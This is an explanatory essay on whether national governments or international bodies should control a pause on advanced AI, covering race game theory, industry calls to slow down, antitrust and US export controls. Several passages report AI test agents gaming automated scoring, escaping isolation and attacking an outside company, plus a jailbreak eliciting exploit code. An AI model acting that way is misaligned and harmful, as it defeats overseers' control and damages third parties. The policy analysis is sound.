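# Who should control a pause on advanced AI: national governments or international bodies

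## What would a pause on advanced AI stop, and who could order it?

A pause on advanced AI would stop work on making the most capable AI systems more capable, either for a fixed period or with no set end date. Most proposals would let existing systems keep running but stop developers from building stronger ones. Supporters mainly fear that AI will become able to do grave damage, or escape human control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Opponents argue that a pause would delay new medicines and economic growth, and let anyone who ignored it take the lead. Someone would need the power to order a pause, check that it is being followed and end it. That could be one national government, several governments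 acting together, or an international body.

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. In 2023 a common proposal was to count any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but newer systems have long since passed that threshold. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI, and they often measure it in arithmetic operations. It matters to anyone planning a pause because officials can count chips and find data centres, whereas software, as the campaign group PauseAI notes in *Implementing a Pause internationally*, is information that people copy easily.

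Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the full form in *When AI builds itself* as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

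### Pause, pacing and two kinds of ban

People who say they want to "pause AI" often want different things. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, made a narrower request in September 2026, asking every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement (*Statement*, 2026). On the same day, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (*Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). Anthropic has asked for less than either. In a June post reported by Scientific American, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development.

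Pacing means slowing AI capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Employees of the leading AI companies asked for the means to do this in July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in September. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, complains that the term could cover many policies and proposes a narrower definition. Governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and compute out of that research and into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safe. Under this proposal, frontier AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

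A conditional ban forbids superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The declaration *Say No To Reckless AI*, whose wording is typical, calls for no development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". PauseAI also proposes a conditional ban. By "pause" it means an international ban on creating superintelligent AI, which it accepts may have to last many years if safety proves hard to demonstrate. Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) calls for the prohibition now, without waiting for "another warning shot". A conditional ban is narrower than a pause because work on frontier systems could continue as long as it stopped short of superintelligence. But nobody can tell in advance that a given training run will produce superintelligence, so a regulator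 would have to set the limit at some earlier point, and the earlier the limit, the more the ban would resemble a general pause.

A permanent ban would forbid superintelligence regardless of future evidence. None of the campaigns just described asks for one, and the idea comes up mostly as a prediction about what a pause would become. Matthew Barnett, who took part in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and various bans on genetic engineering as temporary measures that became permanent.

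### From the six-month letter to the summer of 2026

FLI published its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, and thousands of scientists and businesspeople signed it. But when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism held the debate in which Barnett spoke, the organisers could find nobody to argue for a simple six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of the debate, attributes this to the letter being a compromise between positions that people actually held. Many thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway.

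Two of the objections have outlived the letter. The first is that chips keep improving while training stops, so developers leave a pause with more computing power than they started with (a "compute overhang"), and capabilities may jump. The second is that a pause most disadvantages those who obey it. If the United States stops and China does not, China catches up, and a careless company can catch up with a careful one in the same way. Supporters reply that a pause gives researchers more time to study how to control AI, though that research goes better with advanced models to experiment on.

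The debaters' alternatives to the simple pause differ in who would have to act. A "surgical" pause would start just before AI became dangerous and last about as long as the leading company's head start. That company could pause alone and use the time for safety work. A "regulatory" pause would require a state, because it would last until a government had set up an agency to vet frontier models. A total stop would require nearly every country able to build frontier AI to take part, because any that didn't could continue.

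In 2023 the danger was still fairly distant. By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Its staff estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also reports that the twofold estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models.

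The speed-up is hard to see from outside the companies. IFP notes that independent benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives part of the explanation: people who look only at public models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from a single jump, but that argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. A pause triggered by measured acceleration would therefore depend on figures held by the companies it would stop.

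In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, an outside AI company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 700 agents in the attack, which grew out of their attempts to cheat the test's automatic scoring.

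A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the frontier companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argued that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted these tools prepared for later use and did not call for a change of pace now.

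IFP found evidence that the automation of AI research is advancing quickly. The claims that this would bring serious risks, and that pacing is a good answer to them, rest more on qualitative argument. IFP still favours preparation, partly because it expects a frightened public and its politicians to turn to cruder measures if nothing better is ready. The signatories did not say who should use the tools once they exist, and some clearly had different actors in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the labs should start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the US government gets involved.

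### The possible holders

A company can pause its own work immediately, without anyone's permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced his company to pause its model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). By September, Fortune was reporting that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training. These are the closest things to a real pause so far, but they did not bind anyone else, and a company that stops by its own decision can start again the same way. Amodei implicitly acknowledged these limits in September when he called for the whole industry to slow down (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

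A state can bind every company within its reach, including unwilling ones. Even a state with no frontier developer can have some influence. Aguirre calls on every country to shut companies out of its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, and a large market gives a government some leverage over foreign firms. But a single state cannot stop a developer that is based in another country and does not need customers in that state. A state may also choose a policy that restricts more than it needs to. IFP's example is the recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use for other problems.

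A group of allied states could extend a pause further by controlling the supply of chips. PauseAI describes a supply chain with a single company at each stage: Nvidia in the United States designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines needed to make them. This description dates from the time of GPT-4 and was slightly oversimplified even then, since other firms also design AI chips, but the chain is short enough that a few governments acting together could restrict AI development in countries that had not agreed to a pause. PauseAI expects this control to weaken as hardware gets cheaper and training methods more efficient, and concludes that the rules would have to tighten year by year.

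A joint pause by the United States and China would answer the objection that a rival would catch up, because in most versions of that objection the rival is one of these two. Their governments already hold a dialogue on AI. IFP wants American officials to use it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid capability growth and to prepare ways for each side to verify that the other keeps to agreed limits. These steps fall short of a joint pause. If the two countries did agree to one, every other country would have to live with a limit it had no part in setting, even though it would share the risks if the limit failed.

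Many campaigners have a global body in mind. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by popular video creators, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Its organisers plan to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels, which is sensible because an international body has only the powers that states give it. Those states disagree. According to Aguirre's account of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council that week and asked for cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Guterres could call for pacing but had no power to order it.

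### Who decides, and to whom the decider answers

Neither national nor international control guarantees that a pause will be democratic, even though voters can remove a national government and no single country controls an international body. A legislature could pass a pause with an expiry date, let the courts review it and vote in public on whether to renew it. A president could order the same pause by decree, keep the reasons secret and exempt the state's own laboratories. In either case, companies would face the same orders on the first day. International arrangements vary just as much. Parliaments might ratify a treaty whose inspectors publish what they find, or two leaders might settle the terms privately and tell their publics afterwards.

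In the 2023 debate over a pause, Nora Belrose argued that an international treaty strong enough to work would involve some level of global tyranny. David Manheim replied that treaties often do some good without fully succeeding, and that none so far had led to tyranny. *Pause For Thought* argued that the worry was misplaced, since global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work. That is a fair description of climate agreements, but it hardly applies to a pause run by one powerful government. That government would need no other state's signature and could still escape control at home.

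The conditional ban shows how easy it is to overlook the question of who could order a pause. The ban ends when there is scientific consensus and public buy-in, but somebody has to declare that the consensus exists and decide whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament counts as buy-in. *Say No To Reckless AI* calls for independent oversight with real authority to prohibit, and rules out self-regulation by the industry, but it leaves open whether the overseers answer to a national legislature or to an assembly of states.

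People can be held to account only for what others can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. But according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. A parliament deciding whether to start or lift a pause on this basis would have the evaluators' conclusion but little means of testing it. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

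## Why do companies and countries race when their leaders want to slow down?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly that AI development should slow down. Within ten weeks OpenAI and Google had released new flagship models. The executives may well have meant what they said, since someone can want everyone to slow down and still have good reason to keep going as long as rivals do. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

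### An illustrative race

Suppose two developers, either companies or countries, each choose between pausing and racing. Advanced AI is worth 100 if it arrives safely, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If they make the same choice, they split the 100 equally. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each side's payoff is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The table shows these payoffs for two beliefs about how dangerous racing is.

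| Illustrative figures | Survival if racing is fairly risky | Payoffs | Survival if racing is very risky | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 95% | 47.5 each | 95% | 47.5 each |
| One races alone | 70% | 63 for the racer, 7 for the other | 40% | 36 for the racer, 4 for the other |
| Both race | 60% | 30 each | 30% | 15 each |

If racing is fairly risky, each developer does best by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing has a payoff of 63 and pausing 47.5 if the rival pauses, compared with 30 and 7 if the rival races. So both race and get 30 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a developer that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing. Somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 15.5 would make pausing better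 when the rival pauses, and a penalty of more than 23 would make it better whatever the rival does.

If racing is very risky, a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival pauses, the developer scores 47.5 by pausing and 36 by racing. If the rival races, it scores 4 by pausing and 15 by racing. A joint pause is now stable, since neither side gains by leaving it, but so is a joint race. Which one results depends on trust, because a developer with these payoffs does better by pausing only if it thinks its rival is at least 49 percent likely to pause.

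The prize and how the two sides split it are the same in both halves of the table. Only the beliefs about risk differ, and these determine which game the two sides are playing. The game changes when a developer believes that the chance of survival is less than about 53 percent if it races alone.

The two sides can also disagree about the risk. If one thinks racing is only fairly risky, it will race whatever the other does. The other may be convinced that a joint race leaves only a 30 percent chance of survival, but because it knows its rival will race, it still does better by racing (15) than by pausing alone (4). Both therefore race, even though the more frightened side understands the danger. Pausing alone would be better for that side only if adding a second racer cut the chance of survival to less than a fifth of what it was with one.

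A national government can change the incentives of every developer in its jurisdiction because it can fine or close companies that race. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. For both countries to pause, each government would have to believe that the risk is grave and have some way to verify that the other has stopped.

### What the formal models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team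 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When every team's skill is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, which counts as 1, the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. If it were more careful, the team behind could overtake it by taking slightly greater risks. If enmity falls by half, the leader can double its safety level.

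More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, and, more surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' skill. Suppose two teams are total enemies and their skill varies at random over a range as wide as the whole safety scale. If neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, solving the model gives a 50 percent chance of survival. If both know everyone's skill, the chance falls to 33 percent. With four teams, the figures are 25 and 20 percent. The chance falls because a team that can see a rival close behind knows that too much caution would lose it the race.

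Later work makes that result less general. In *Racing to the precipice*, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets a lead raise the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and compares races in which rivals' capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. Rivals who discover that they are nearly level take fewer precautions, while rivals who discover a wide gap can take more. Publishing measurements of each country's progress might therefore make a lopsided race safer but a close one more dangerous.

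That finding is about capabilities, so it is not a reason to hide whether a country is keeping its promises. Each side needs to know this about the other in the very-risky game above. An inspection system could in principle report that a country has stopped training large models without reporting how good its existing ones are, although in practice the two may be hard to separate.

The length of the race also matters. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers who can skip safety steps to move faster, at the risk of a setback or a reprimand. When one of them can win soon, those who ignore safety altogether tend to do best, and everyone else is worse off. When the race is long, the results are more mixed, and under some conditions society would do better if developers took more risks. Rules that suit a short race can do harm in a long one, so a regulator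 would need some idea of how soon a developer could win.

Nobody has fitted these models to real data, and they represent each competitor as a single decision-maker with one goal. A real AI company's investors, its employees and the government that oversees it may all disagree about the risk.

### The call to slow down

The weekend of 12 September 2026 came close to a natural test of all this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published that Saturday, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had shown what a misaligned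 group of agents could attempt. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

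For the second step, he wanted regulation to cover every frontier company in the United States, so that none would lose out by slowing down. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that he preferred "checkpoints" based on a model's capabilities. For example, a model that could escape common test environments would need certified evidence of alignment before release. He thought limits on training compute or on companies' internal use of AI would be easier to game.

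According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He considered a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. Parekh adds that Amodei ranked a full pause as the hardest and thought it unlikely any time soon.

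In terms of the table, the evaluators would let companies see how their rivals behave, and regulation would change what companies gain by racing. The third step has no equivalent of regulation, so Amodei was least confident about it.

Dario Amodei's main rivals agreed with him within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed pacing at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. His company also sells Anthropic a good deal of data-centre capacity (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

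Endorsing a direction is easy, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. Altman said that safety measures have "significant costs" and that progress should be slower than it otherwise could be, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, so even the large American developers did not fully agree.

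### The replies

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, was the most prominent dissenter. He told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people predicting it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He accepted that safety concerns are legitimate but considered them a matter for engineers. He said companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", and that existing law should hold them to account. Huang had recently sounded closer to Amodei, saying that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

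Huang questioned the motives of others, but he is hardly neutral himself, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold. His argument still deserves an answer. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he described recursive self-improvement as a set of reasonable engineering methods that a company can use internally, because it must test the product before release anyway (龙 (2026), *黄仁勋发声*, in Chinese). But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a check before release would have come too late.

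David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House AI czar until March, told the companies that they were the frontier developers and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He wrote that they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If they failed to slow down voluntarily, he would regard the whole campaign as "another bid for regulatory capture".

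Sacks is right that any company is free to slow itself down. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of Astra, its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. But his dare tests a company's sincerity only if a sincere company would pause alone, and in the table pausing alone scores 7 or 4. Even a company that cared a great deal about safety might refuse, particularly if it expected a less careful rival to take its place.

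The US government was best placed to change the incentives of American companies, but in the days after the essay it refused to do so. President Trump said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with AI, and wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS". He promised an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force and a new AI czar, without naming anyone. He had already telephoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit to call the fears a hoax. Someone who believes that the risk is a hoax and that the winner takes everything has no reason to pause, whatever China does. Trump did, however, sign a voluntary accord with the companies on 29 September.

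Beijing objected mainly to the terms in Amodei's essay, which asked for cooperation with China but also for continued limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to compute.

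Xi Jinping had called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Still, Berkowitz saw no sign that Chinese developers were having second thoughts like those of developers in California. Chinese officials could believe the risk is real and still suspect that an American slowdown would only be a way to keep China behind.

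### The antitrust problem

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. So Amodei wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before beginning.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they argue the chief rivals in AI agreed on 12 September that progress should be slower than competition would make it, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs object to a private deal, but not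 to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

It is far from clear that the plaintiffs will win. Their main evidence is an essay and some public replies, and the companies can say that they reached the same opinion separately. But for pacing to work, the companies would need something much closer to an agreement, with shared limits and a way to check them, and the more definite they made it, the easier it would be to attack in court. Sacks's advice that the companies should just agree would expose them to this legal risk.

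Congress could remove the antitrust barrier, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would let them collaborate under an antitrust exemption. He feared they would collude and stifle competition. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

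A legal requirement would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same government limit do not need to agree with one another or trust each other to hold back. This is a strong practical argument for having a national government control at least the domestic part of a pause.

### Money and the next round of models

Amodei blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse, and his own company faces those incentives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion and had just had two profitable quarters. A company making that pitch has to persuade investors that it will grow very quickly. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya suspected that the proposed slowdown was part of the pitch and would concentrate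 power with Anthropic.

Anthropic's finances show how hard it would be for the company to stop racing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but also an operating loss of $567 million. The company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It can pay for this only if revenue keeps rising steeply, and better models are the main thing it has to sell.

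Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI lost money or time by taking these steps, which makes them better evidence of intent than the messages of 12 September.

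Companies kept releasing new models, however. Meta, which had never agreed to slow down, introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, ranked first on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a version of the model it had said it would slow. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 17 November. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counts it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

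These releases do not prove that the companies broke their word. Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and a model released in November may have been mostly trained before September. Some of the models might have come out even sooner without the extra safety work. But no company had published how fast it would otherwise have moved, so outsiders could not tell whether any of them had slowed down. They could see four large developers releasing stronger models within a few weeks of one another, as they would have in a race.

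### Is a democratic lead a safety measure?

Some people who take the risks seriously think the United States should try to get further ahead. Four months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that democracies should build a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly because the Chinese government could use advanced AI for repression at home and military advantage abroad. It also argued that a close race is less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks China is more likely to engage seriously on safety when the United States is well ahead.

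Some evidence suggests that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. An American government testing centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But these figures describe protection against misuse. The July attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents, so a good record of refusing bad requests doesn't show that a developer can control its systems.

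The formal models support part of the argument. In *Racing to the precipice*, a team with twice the lead can maintain twice the level of safety. But safety in that model also falls as enmity rises, and Anthropic would extend the lead by tightening export controls, which Beijing already regards as containment. If the lead and the hostility grow in the same proportion, the leader can be no more cautious than before. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why anyone assumes the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

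The strongest reply is that a lead makes nobody safer until the leader uses some of it to slow down. In the model the leader always does, because it has no other use for its lead. A real company can use the same months to win customers, and a real government can use them to build weapons. Amodei wrote that the lead of American companies limits how much democracies can slow down, and that beyond this point Chinese projects "will pull ahead".

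Amodei hoped that slowing down might give alignment research "an extra year or two." In May, Anthropic had estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two could easily use up a lead of that size, so his plan needs either the much longer lead that Anthropic wants to create or an agreement with China. Parekh reports that Amodei saw a window of three to five years in which the United States could keep its lead by controlling chips and preventing the theft of American models. During that time, the United States would be asking China to accept a growing disadvantage and to trust that the United States would use its lead to proceed cautiously. That promise would be easier to believe if a law fixed in advance how much of the lead American companies had to give up, and if someone other than those companies enforced it.

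## What can one government do on its own?

Someone has to enforce a limit on AI development, and national governments already have courts, police and tax collectors, which an international body would have to rely on. Most of the leading developers are American, and so is the chip designer Nvidia, so the US government can regulate a large part of the industry through domestic law. It can also act faster than countries can negotiate a treaty, which usually takes years. In June 2026, it gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign access to the company's two most capable models.

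Governments' current powers mostly concern who may use a finished model. Hardly any of these powers would let an official order a company to stop training the next one.

### How Washington took two models off the market

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its AI models. The company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public that week. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected customers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign person use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered foreign employees in its American offices.

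Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered, and Rozenshtein (2026) reports both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the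 flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Outsiders still can't tell who was right, because the government has not published the evidence it acted on. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the threat and that it had received only verbal evidence. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account. Its own tests later showed that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

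It is also unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

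The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had been off the general market for 18 days. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's account, Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, and government testers had checked its safeguards.

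Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He did not say what would count as a breach or offer the company a hearing or an appeal, and the detailed terms remain secret.

The episode shows that one government can remove a frontier model from the world market in an evening. But it was a recall, and the published terms did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor. The terms may have slowed Anthropic's research somewhat, since foreign staff lost access to the models. Rozenshtein points out that this loss of access could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

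### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets it privately inform a company that a particular export needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had often sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and the company's own foreign researchers.

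The main legal difficulty is that people who use Fable 5 never receive the model. They send questions and get answers over the internet, while the weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on servers Anthropic controls. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

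Commerce could reply that access to a model lets a rival copy it through distillation, in which a developer asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can also reconstruct something like an ordinary program's source code from the finished version, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, thinks some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That theory would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

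An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the legal question unresolved. A government can still use a legally doubtful power in an emergency, because few companies will risk criminal penalties to test it over a weekend. But it is a poor basis for a pause of several years, because a company losing billions of dollars would have a strong reason to go to court.

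### What the government asked of OpenAI

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that suggested a lighter approach. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers of models above a secret threshold could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press reports that the final order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

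OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to around 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had not expected such a severe limit.

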